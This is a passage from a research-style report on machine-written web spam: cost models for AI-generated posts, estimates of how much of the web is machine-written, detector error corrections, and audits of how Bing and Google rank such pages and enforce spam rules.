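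AI tools now reduce some of the other costs. A site builder can produce the design and all the pages from a title and a few short descriptions, although forum members complained that AI-built pages often lacked proper titles and headings, which confused search engines' crawlers. Models can also write the harmless posts that build up an account's reputation, and Hughes and colleagues found members of the underground forums complaining about this. People who run automated accounts on social networks still pay for proxies to hide where the traffic comes from, and they still make the accounts act slowly and irregularly to avoid bans. The researchers found almost no discussion until January 2026 of AI agents doing the logistics of cybercrime, such as setting up servers. Since then, forum members have widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming, but beginners still complain that they can't get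 anything useful out of it.

Spammers can buy old web addresses to get the long site history that a model can't provide. In Bing's results, He and Govindan found 1,669 mostly machine-written sites whose addresses had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of these addresses had previously been nearly empty or had gone unarchived for years, compared with about 6% for other sites. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic articles on topics from weather to tattoos. *GEOHunter* describes operators who don't have to build their own sites or links because they publish on platforms that AI answer systems already trust.

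### A cost model from 2023

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) asked when a language model would save propagandists money. It compares a person who writes short social media posts with one who checks a model's drafts. Let $w$ be the hourly wage, $L$ the number of posts a person can write in an hour, $a$ how many times faster checking is than writing, $u$ the share of drafts that are usable, and $i$ the cost of generating a draft. The model saves money if

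$$\frac{1}{u}\left(\frac{w}{aL}+i\right)<\frac{w}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the cost of writing a post by hand. The bracket on the left is the cost of generating and checking one draft, and $1/u$ is the number of drafts needed for each usable post.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and a pace of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reports on Russian operations. Studies of programmers suggested that checking was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. In the middle of these ranges, a post costs about 36 cents to write by hand. A draft costs about 7 cents to generate and check, so if three drafts in four are usable, a post costs about 10 cents. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and found that, on average, a model saved money once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). A highly reliable model cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

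Musser also considered AI companies that monitor their customers and block propagandists, assuming that each block would add half an hour to two hours of labour. If 75% of a model's drafts were usable and no other model was available, a company would have to detect about 4% of the drafts to make propagandists go back to writing by hand. If propagandists could download another model with 70% usable drafts, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts, much less than the $3 million a model would save. Monitoring would probably do even less against commercial spam, because a request for an article about headphones looks the same whether or not a spammer sends it.

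The prices are out of date (GPT-4 then cost about $60 per million tokens), but the finding that labour costs far more than the model still matters for spam. If a reviewer earns $15 an hour and spends a minute on each article, review adds 25 cents, so a two-cent article needs 54 visits to break even instead of four. Spammers can skip review more easily than propagandists can, because many advertisements earn money from a visit even if the article is wrong.

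Musser also points out that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, which supports the sceptics. If writing were a fifth of the budget, cutting its cost by 70% would reduce the total by only 14%.

### Who makes money from machine-written sites?

The best evidence on the businesses involved comes from a study by He and Govindan, which compared 10,070 sites whose text came mostly from language models with 13,851 other sites. In their sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, as did 59.9% of the others. The researchers counted a site as financially motivated if it sold something, carried advertisements or affiliate links, or seemed to exist mainly for SEO.

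A financial motive does not make a site spam. Many of the sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that used a model to describe their services. Much of the gap in financial motive between the two groups probably arises because few people use models to write personal or organisational sites. Such sites made up about 2% of the machine-written group and 20% of the other group. Among sites in Bing's results for how-to queries, a financial motive was about equally common in both groups.

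Machine-written sites were more likely than other sites to use the entry-level advertising services Google AdSense (16.9% against 12.1%) and Ezoic (2.4% against 0.9%), and less likely to use more selective or sophisticated networks (3.7% against 6.3%). Only 3.1% asked for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and they made less use of newsletter tools. These last two gaps appeared in every category of site, so the mix of businesses doesn't explain them. The owners seem to rely on visitors who come once, which makes sense if a page needs only a few visits to pay for itself.

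A site like this only has to look trustworthy for a moment. Capital Gains' *Cheaper Production Makes Verification Expensive* argues that people judge a format partly by what it used to cost to produce, and that demand for checking catches up only later. If so, readers may still give a polished article with a named author some of the trust they learned to give when such articles were expensive to produce.

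The largest group of sites that He and Govindan traced to one owner fits this description. Its 18 sites share an AdSense account, and each covers a narrow subject such as eggs. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they have more than 290,000 posts, with between 8,358 and 26,316 on each site. The posts would have cost about $4.4 million at $15 each, but only $5,800 at two cents each. Under the earlier assumption about advertising, the owner could recover the $5,800 with an average of four visits per post. The researchers did not measure what the sites earn.

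Shared ownership was more common among machine-written sites in general. Among sites with an identifiable AdSense account, 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared it with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of the others. Both figures are probably too low, because an owner can open several accounts and the study covered only a sample of the web.

Another group of 32 sites had no advertisements or affiliate links. The sites looked identical, ran on the same code, and published generic articles on subjects such as jewellery and science. All of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. Such a page can make money without readers, so link fees replace $v\times m$ in the break-even condition. Language models have made it cheaper to produce pages that carry paid links, but the value of these links depends on whether search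 engines discount them.

### Popular queries and rare ones

On popular queries, cheap writing mostly increases the number of spam pages. Suppose a query brings spam pages 6,000 visits, worth $30. Spammers will keep adding pages until the average page breaks even, which happens at two pages if each costs $15 and at 1,500 if each costs two cents. There are then 750 times as many pages, but they share the same 6,000 visits unless they also displace better pages.

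Rare queries are different, because previously nobody would have paid for an article answering them. Demand Media offered Spangler the title "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". The writer Clay Shirky told him that the company would eventually reach questions too rare to answer at a profit, but didn't know whether that would take two years or fifty. Language models lower the cost of writing, so that limit is now much further away.

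By a rough calculation, cutting the cost of an article from $15 to two cents makes 750 times as many topics profitable but slightly less than doubles the possible audience. Suppose each visit earns half a cent, so a $15 article needs 3,000 visits to break even and a two-cent article needs four. Suppose also that the most popular topic can bring its page 3 million visits, the second half as many, the third a third as many, and so on. The first 1,000 topics would then bring at least 3,000 visits each, or about 22 million in total, and the first 750,000 would bring at least four each, or about 42 million in total. The additional topics would earn only about $99,000, and covering them would cost about $11 million with human writers or $15,000 with a model.

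Lower writing costs alone can therefore bring spam to a great many queries that were not worth targeting before. This is more than extra spam on the same queries, but each new query has a tiny audience, and publishing costs would keep the rarest ones unprofitable. The spread to rare queries becomes a difference in kind if search engines protect people less well on them than on popular ones. That is plausible, because spam on a rare query has few good pages to compete with and few past visitors whose behaviour could expose it.

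## How much of the web is machine-written?

If an article costs two cents, one would expect people to publish many machine-written pages. Several groups have tried to count them, with estimates ranging from 10% to 74%. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol estimated in a 2022 report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

Estimates differ mostly because groups counted different things. Some sampled from all web pages and others only from new ones. Some counted pages and others whole sites. Some also included pages that a person wrote and a model then edited.

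Every group relied on detectors, often Pangram or Binoculars. Pangram is a commercial detector trained on examples of human and machine text, and a smaller version, Open Pangram, is free. Binoculars is also free and needs no such examples. It uses one language model to measure how improbable a text's words are and how improbable a second model's predictions for the same text are, then divides the first measure by the second. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text, since language models tend to produce probable words.

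### All the pages on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Open Pangram to analyze almost half a million English pages that Common Crawl had archived since January 2021. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that a model had written or substantially edited them.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) got more than twice that figure from the same archive a month later. They sampled 5.1 million pages, in any language, from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last crawl contained text that a model had written or edited, up from very few before 2022.

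One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Let $\theta$ be the true share of machine-written pages, $s$ the share of those pages that the detector catches, and $e$ its false positive rate, meaning the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. The detector then flags a share

$$f=s\,\theta+e\,(1-\theta)$$

of all pages, and solving for the true share gives

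$$\theta=\frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

To estimate the false positive rate, $e$, the researchers used the 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained so little machine-written text that nearly every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages from those years and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. As a check, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. To estimate the detection rate, $s$, they used texts of known origin. Open Pangram caught 72.5% of the fully machine-written English texts, but only 36.3% of those in other languages. In the full model, the researchers also let the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length and type of site, and weighted the sample to match the whole archive.

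Correcting for the detector's errors does little to close the gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Bestvater and colleagues' pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72.5% of the machine-written pages, their 10% estimate rises to (10 − 1)/(72.5 − 1), or 12.6%. Comparing only English pages widens the gap, because Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

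Leaving out short pages also raised Visokay and colleagues' estimate. They excluded any page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which removed roughly two in five of the archive's pages. Among the pages they kept, the estimated machine-written share was 15.2% for the shortest and 30.2% for those of 300 words or more. They calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they included pages of every length.

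That is still more than 10%. The two groups may also have set the detector differently. On English pages from before 2022, it flagged about 1% of Bestvater and colleagues' sample, but between 2.5% and 7.9% of Visokay and colleagues', depending on how well linked the site was. A stricter setting gives fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written pages, so the 10% is probably too low.

The 23.6% estimate is also less certain than its 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. After 2022, a rise in flags can mean more machine-written pages or more false alarms, and nobody has a large sample of recent web pages of known origin. The main model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once, at the start of 2022. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. When the researchers let the false positive rate drift between crawls in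 a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. They had hoped a second detector, Binoculars, would help separate the two explanations, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

Simple word counts also show the rise, so there is little doubt that it happened. Bestvater and colleagues counted words typical of language models, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026, and em dashes roughly doubled. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may have picked up some of these habits, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change.

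### New pages

Counting only new pages gives a higher machine-written share, since older pages were written before ChatGPT existed. Bestvater and colleagues found that in July 2026 the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, compared with 10% among all pages. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages are that recent. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that pages with a detectable date are not a random subset of the web. Articles and blog posts, for instance, are more likely to carry a date than a page listing a shop's opening hours.

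*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, the AI-text detector Pangram classified about 35% of new websites as machine-written or machine-assisted, up from practically none before ChatGPT. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, the researchers sampled newly archived addresses from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that keeps copies of web pages. They fetched the oldest copy of each page and kept its longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. They did not correct the 35% figure for detector errors, but Pangram had made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in their own tests. Those tests used 20 human and 20 machine texts of each length.

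The two 35% figures, which Pew presents as comparable, match closely partly by coincidence. Pew's own figure is an average over pages from nearly four years, including months when few people used language models, so the share among its newest pages is presumably higher.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about half of new articles are machine-written. The firm took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The machine-written share of new articles was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It was 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

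Detector errors probably didn't inflate these figures much. The three detectors each wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and they missed less than 5% of the test articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. The share is high mainly because Graphite sampled only pages with a publication date, at least 100 words and code that labels them as articles, which left out most of the web's product pages, forums and contact pages. An earlier version of the study, which Axios covered in October 2025, used only one detector, Surfer, and gave figures about three percentage points higher.

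The highest estimate comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), which found some machine-written text on 74.2% of 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, and the study used a detector that Ahrefs was about to release to its customers. Gandon (2026), in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, gives the breakdown: 2.5% of the pages were purely machine-written, 71.7% were a mixture and 25.8% were purely human. The estimate therefore falls to 2.5% if only purely machine-written pages are counted.

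Detectors disagree much more about mixed text than about pure cases. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found machine-assisted text in 1.9% of articles and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed, both far below the 71.7% reported for another sample. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. There may be no correct figure, since, as Axios points out, people use models to outline, draft, rewrite and edit.

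### Whole sites, and the problem of false alarms

If machine-written sites are rare, a large share of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-written and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 1,000 sites, a detector that catches all 50 machine-written ones will also flag an average of 9.5 of the other 950, so about one flag in six is wrong. If only 1% of sites were machine-written, about half of the flags would be wrong. If 25% were, about 3% of the flags would be wrong.

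Estimates for university and government pages are the most doubtful. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 1.03% of .edu pages from early 2026 as machine-written, but also 0.57% of those from early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps half of the recent flags are false alarms.

He and Govindan reduced the problem by judging sites instead of pages. They took at least 15 pages from each site and extracted the main text. They discarded pages that had fewer than 200 tokens, were mostly lists or fragments, or shared more than half their text with other pages on the same site. Binoculars then scored each remaining page. The researchers summarised each site's scores with nine numbers, the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fell. A simple classifier multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold.

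To set the weights, they used sites archived in 2014, which people must have written, and copies of some of those sites in which language models had replaced the main text. In 90% of their trials, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human-written sites. At that rate, the 950 human-written sites in the example would produce about one false alarm instead of 9.5. One of the misclassified sites hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that language models assign every verse a high probability. The classifier also flagged hardly any sites where a model had only polished human prose, so this method, unlike most of the others, largely excludes model-edited text.

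The researchers classified 7.3% of 117,069 Common Crawl sites from 2020 to 2026 as mostly machine-written. They dated each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. The machine-written share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025, and 20.9% for January to July 2026. The last figure comes from only 2,839 sites, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers suspect that their detector, Binoculars, misses text from newer models, and they treat all their figures as minimums.

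These figures apply to fairly large sites. The researchers started with about 1.3 million sites, and only 9% had the required 15 suitable pages of English prose, so a plumber's five-page site would not count.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Detector | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10%, written or substantially edited |
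| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 35%, written or substantially edited |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500 or more characters, any language | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 23.6%, written or edited |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, judged by one paragraph | Mid-2025 | Pangram, uncorrected | About 35%, written or assisted |
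| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | Average of three, uncorrected | 49.9%, mostly machine-written |
| Law | New pages | April 2025 | Ahrefs' own | 74.2%, any machine-written text |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in the period | January–July 2026 | Binoculars, pooled by site | 20.9%, mostly machine-written |

### How the total can rise while the share of new pages stays level

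Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had been level since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages had been rising faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. Both findings can be true because old pages stay online and new ones only gradually outnumber them.

Suppose the web starts with 1,000 human-written pages and gains 250 a year, half of them machine-written, and that nobody deletes anything.

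| Year | Machine-written pages | All pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 125 | 1,250 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 1,500 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 375 | 1,750 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 25.0% |

If half of new pages are machine-written every year, the machine-written share of all pages rises slowly toward 50%. But it rises by less each year (10.0 points, then 6.7, 4.7 and 3.6), whereas on the real web the rise sped up. Part of the reason growth was slow before 2025 is that most new articles in 2023 were still human-written. Even so, a constant share of new pages cannot make the overall share rise faster and faster unless people also publish more pages or remove more old ones.

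Growth in the machine-written share of English pages also sped up, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year, so growth outside English isn't the explanation. Machine writing may have kept spreading on pages that Graphite did not sample, such as those of shops and small businesses, or site owners may have rewritten old pages. A rise in false alarms, which Visokay and colleagues could not rule out, would have the same effect.

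Machine writing has spread to older sites. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites that had at least four pages from before ChatGPT's release and four from after. On 14.0% of them, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a difference. A site about employee benefits, for example, kept the same author's name and topics, but its posts became more formulaic and their median length fell from 474 words to 373.

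### Machine-written pages and the link filter

The sceptics rely on links to help keep spam away from readers. Visokay and colleagues tested whether machine-written pages are poorly linked. They ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, divided them into six tiers, and assigned each page its domain's tier.

The most-linked tier contains only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Yahoo, Harvard and the Internet Archive. In August 2026, 11.6% of its pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text. The share rose with each lower tier, reaching 27.5% in the least-linked one, which is full of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Adjusting for language, length and domain type hardly changed the differences, giving 11.1% in the top tier and 26.7% in the bottom tier. Domain type mattered separately, with a share of 29.5% on .com, 14.6% on .org and about 6% on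 .edu and .gov.

The two least-linked tiers account for 78.8% of the growth in the machine-written share since December 2021, or 17.1 of 21.7 percentage points. They also hold 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages, so their share of the growth is only somewhat larger than their share of pages. Nearly all of their contribution came from machine writing becoming more common within the two tiers, where its share rose by 24.0 points on average, compared with 16.0 points in the other four. Machine-written text has therefore become common throughout the web, though it is more than twice as common on the least-linked sites as on the most-linked ones.

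This gives some support to the sceptics. A search engine that favours well-linked sites will push machine-written pages down on average, without recognising them. But links alone would have only a modest effect. A site's PageRank can be read as the share of time that a surfer who follows links at random would spend there. The most-linked tier holds 30.2% of all PageRank over the period of the study, the next tier 10.1% and the least-linked tier 21.3%. In the second tier, 13.2% of pages are machine-written, and the share in each of the three tiers below it must be between 13.2% and 27.5%. By a rough calculation, this surfer would land on a machine-written page 16% to 21% of the time, compared with 23.6% for somebody who picked pages at random. A search engine can be much more selective than the surfer, because it has to fill only about ten places.

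A search engine may have few well-linked pages to choose from, though, for the rare queries that have become worth targeting because text is now easy to produce. If every page that matches a query is on an obscure site, a poor link score doesn't put a spam page at a disadvantage. The tiers also rank whole domains, so a spam post on a large publishing platform counts as part of a well-linked site.

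The tiers also don't show that search engines have demoted anything, because the researchers did not look at search results or count visitors. They mention a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville as typical of the least-linked sites, and such businesses had few links long before language models.

### Are machine-written pages worse?

None of these counts measures spam, because a detector can't determine why somebody published a page or whether the page is useful. Most of the counts include articles that a model only edited, and all of them miss spam that people still write by hand or copy. To measure spam, somebody would have to judge the pages, as Ntoulas and colleagues did in their 2006 study.

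Dolezal and colleagues tested whether some qualities of text had changed as machine writing spread. They surveyed 853 American adults about six common complaints, and a majority agreed with each one. For each complaint, the researchers then chose a measurable feature of their monthly samples and correlated it with the month's share of machine-written or machine-assisted text. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two were unrelated.

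| Complaint | Monthly measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False statements are more common | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
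| Text is longer and emptier | How far the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Everybody writes in the same style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results on ideas and tone are statistically significant. The direct comparisons between pages are more convincing than the correlations over time, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the rise of machine writing. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.70 for machine-written or machine-assisted pages and 0.34 for the others. Similarity in meaning was about a third higher for the machine-written or machine-assisted pages (0.070 against 0.053), but both scores are close to zero on a scale where 1 means identical.

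The models may not have caused either difference. Much of the machine-written text is on business sites, and advertising copy is cheerful and repetitive whoever writes it. A fair test would compare machine-written and human-written pages of the same type.

Compression was the best single test for spam in 2006, but pages in general have not become more repetitive as the machine-written share has grown.

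The result on accuracy would matter most to readers, and the evidence for it is thin. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each article, and 50 people each checked the claims from five articles. That makes at most 250 articles over almost three years, or fewer than eight articles and 40 claims a month. If one claim in ten were false, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about five percentage points, enough to hide a moderate decline in accuracy. The checkers also took 41 minutes on average for up to 25 claims, or less than two minutes each. The result gives no reason to think that the web has become much less accurate, but it can't show that machine-written pages are as reliable as others. An accurate page can also be spam, if it was made to carry advertisements and only repeats what ten other pages have explained.

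## Do search engines keep machine-written spam out of their results?

Sceptics expect search engines to keep users from seeing most machine-written spam. Bevendorff and colleagues judged by hand how much spam appeared in product searches in 2022 and 2023, but more recent audits count all machine-written pages or sites, including useful ones. These audits can show whether search engines exclude machine-written text in general, and they give a rough upper limit on the amount of machine-written spam in the results.

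### An audit of Bing

He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 queries between February and August 2025. Each query was the title of a random article on wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. The top 20 results came from 59,046 sites. Their classifier needs 15 suitable pages from a site, and the researchers could get that many from 18,169 of the sites. The classifier labelled 13.6% of those 18,169 sites mostly machine-written. At least one such site was in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

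Machine-written sites were less common than the 43.8% suggests, because a query counted if just one of its ten results led to such a site. The 2,470 machine-written sites appeared about 6.1 times each, making up roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 7.5%. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers could not classify most of the sites. Among results from the sites they did classify, about 14% led to a machine-written one.

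Machine-written sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11 and a mean of 11.7 against 11.2. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier audit from the same project, used 2,000 wikiHow titles. It classified 10.0% of 10,232 sites as machine-written and found no statistically significant sign that they ranked lower. The researchers took this to suggest that Bing was not effectively penalising such sites.

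That doesn't quite follow, because the comparison covers only sites that reached the top 20. If Bing had removed nine in ten machine-written sites, the rest could still rank about as high as other sites. To tell how many Bing removed, we would need to know how common machine-written sites were among all those it could have shown. In the Common Crawl sample, the share was 7.3% for 2020 to 2026 as a whole, but 25.0% for sites that first appeared in early 2025. Bing's 13.6% lies between the two, so Bing may have excluded some machine-written sites, but it clearly did not exclude nearly all of them.

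The audit also can't show how many of these sites were spam. Results for how-to queries probably overstate the problem, because these queries call for generic instructions, which language models write easily.

### Machine-written pages in Google's results

Most of the evidence on Google comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Graphite is an agency that helps companies attract visitors from search, Ahrefs sells SEO software that includes a detector for machine-written text, and Originality.ai sells such a detector to publishers.

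For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords in June 2025. It kept the English articles and lists and ran them through Surfer's detector. The detector classified 14% of them as more than half machine-written, but only 7% of those ranked first. It classified 14.1% of articles about productivity and 4.7% of news as nearly all machine-written.

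False alarms matter when the shares are this low. Graphite found that this detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. Correcting for both errors, as Visokay and colleagues did for the whole web, lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. If the detector is equally accurate at every position, the top result is less than a third as likely to be machine-written as the average one.

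Graphite also took keywords that had both human-written and machine-written articles and picked one of each at random. The human-written article tended to rank higher, and chance would produce such a result less than one time in a million. But with thousands of keywords, even a tiny difference can be that statistically significant, and Graphite did not report how large the difference was.

An earlier study, Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, covered 2,200 keywords in 2024 and found that 12% of articles were more than half machine-written. Graphite concluded that human-written articles outranked the rest. For half of the keywords, the best human-written article was in the top five, while the best machine-written one was on the second page half the time. This comparison is unfair because a keyword usually had several human-written articles in the sample but seldom more than one machine-written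 article, and the best of several tends to outrank a single one. A single article placed at random among 20 positions would also land on the second page half the time.

Ahrefs found much weaker effects. Ong (2025), in *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)*, looked at the top 20 results for 100,000 random keywords. Search Engine Journal reports that the correlation between a page's machine-written share and its position was 0.011, which is practically zero.

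A year later, Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, examined top-ten results from June 2026. Ahrefs had enough text to classify about 150,000 of the million pages. Of the pages in first place, 8.4% had text that was at least 80% machine-written, and the share of such pages rose fairly steadily to 11.7% in tenth place. This seems to contradict Ong's result, but the relationship is still very weak. Law's percentages imply a correlation of only about 0.03.

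| Study | Results examined | What counted as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, 2024 | Google's top 20, articles only | More than half of the text | 12% |
| Graphite, June 2025 | Google's top 20, articles only | More than half of the text | 14% overall, 7% in first place |
| Ong, 2025 | Google's top 20 | All of the text | 4.6% |
| Law, June 2026 | Google's top ten, pages of 350 words or more | At least 80% of the text | 8.4% in first place, 11.7% in tenth |
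| He and Govindan, 2025 | Bing's top 20, how-to queries | Most of the site | 13.6% of classified sites |

Law also checked whether pages got into Google's index, using a separate sample with one page per domain. At least 40% of the pages with the most machine-written text were in the index, compared with at least 49% of those with the least. The gap was wider for impressions, which count how often a page appears in people's search results. Pages that were less than half machine-written got two to three times as many impressions as the rest. Law points out that sites full of machine-written text may be newer or less established, so Google may not be reacting to the text at all.

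Law found no sudden drop in impressions over the following months, but SEO consultants have published many graphs of sites that grew quickly on machine-written articles and then collapsed. Both can be right, because consultants pick out dramatic cases, while Law used only pages that were still online, which leaves out sites whose owners had given up.

### Do Google and Bing differ?

The studies do not show a clear difference between Google and Bing. In Law's Google data, pages with at least 80% machine-written text had an average position of about 5.8, compared with about 5.5 for other pages. That is a gap of 0.3 places out of ten, while He and Govindan found a gap of 0.5 places out of 20 on Bing. If anything, Google's gap was slightly larger relative to the number of results, but Law judged pages and He and Govindan judged whole sites, with different detectors and queries. The main evidence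 that Google is stricter is Graphite's finding of a much steeper decline in machine-written text towards the top of Google's results, which Law's larger study did not reproduce.

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) applied one detector to the pages that AI answer systems cite. It flagged 27.8% of the citations from Microsoft's Copilot and 14.7% of those from Google's Gemini as machine-written. Because Microsoft also runs Bing, this is an indirect hint that Bing might let more machine-written text through, though a chatbot does not have to cite pages in the order a search engine ranks them.

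Running the same queries on both engines and applying the same classifier to the results would settle the question. This is difficult with Google, whose spam policies forbid automated queries without permission. He and Govindan also noted that Google's API, unlike Bing's, did not return the same results as its website.

### Google's rule on scaled content abuse

In March 2024, Google widened its rule on automatically generated content to cover what it calls "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. Google's examples include using AI to produce many pages that add no value, stitching together text from other people's pages, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

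The rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which Google has to infer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, notes that Google has never published a number of pages or a publishing rate that breaks the rule. An automated system called SpamBrain demotes some offenders without telling them. Google's staff impose manual actions on others, who receive a written notice and can appeal. Offenders can also lose the right to show Google's advertisements, which would hurt sites that rely on AdSense for income but not sites that earn their money by selling links.

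On the same day, Google banned two other practices. Expired domain abuse means buying an old web address and using its reputation to rank worthless content. Site reputation abuse means publishing other people's pages on a well-regarded site so that they rank better than they would elsewhere. Both rules protect the signals that the sceptics rely on, because a good link record is little use as a filter if spammers can buy or rent one.

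Google demoted mass-produced machine text even before it adopted the new rule. Rijo describes how a marketer used AI to write about 1,800 articles for the startup Causal, on the same topics as a rival's spreadsheet tutorials. The marketer boasted about it in November 2023. Causal had about 610,000 visits at the start of October, but by the middle of December its traffic had dropped by more than two-thirds, to 190,000.

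Google predicted in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that its changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April it announced that the reduction had been 45%. Google measured this itself and did not publish the starting level, the definition of low quality or the sample of queries. The figure also includes the effect of work dating back to 2022, so it isn't an estimate of the March changes' effect alone.

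### What outsiders measured

Originality.ai has tracked the top 20 Google results for 500 popular informational queries since 2019. In *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*, the company reports that its detector flagged 8.48% of pages as AI content in December 2023 and 7.43% on 5 March 2024. Google announced its March changes that same day, so they can't have caused the fall. The share then rose to 10.18% by 23 March and 11.34% by 22 April, just after Google had finished making the changes.

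This suggests that the changes didn't target machine writing itself. It doesn't refute Google's claim, because Google was counting low-quality pages rather than machine-written ones, and useful machine-written pages may have replaced bad human-written ones.

Originality.ai also found that every site in its sample that received a manual action from Google in March 2024 had published machine-written posts. On half of these sites, at least 90% of the posts were machine-written. Google therefore penalized some heavy users of language models, but the sample doesn't show how many others it missed.

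The best academic evidence from this period concerns the reliability of sites. In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected Google's first page of results for 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) scored these results using published ratings of each domain's trustworthiness. Between the first and last rounds, Google completed two spam updates and three core updates, which are general changes to its ranking. Only about a third of the pages that appeared for a query in one round were still there in the next, but the average score rose only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.792.

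If low-quality results were rare, even a large fall in them would barely change the average score. Suppose 3% of results had a score of 0.1, and Google replaced 45% of them with pages that scored 0.8. The average would rise by just over 0.009, close to what the researchers observed. So the study is compatible with Google's 45%, but only if low-quality results were scarce to begin with. Domain scores are also a crude measure of spam, because they miss spam pages on reputable sites.

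Robertson and colleagues also looked for data voids, which are queries with few good results. Until about August 2024, Google put a warning banner on a few of them. The researchers trained a model to recognise similar queries and found 29 to 58 times as many as had carried banners, between 0.44% and 1.16% of all the searches. Many of the queries that had carried a banner still returned unreliable sites after it was removed. Some of these queries were about conspiracy theories, so they are a poor sample of ordinary searches, but they show that Google's ranking does little to keep out unreliable sites when few reliable pages match.

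### The spam updates of 2025 and 2026

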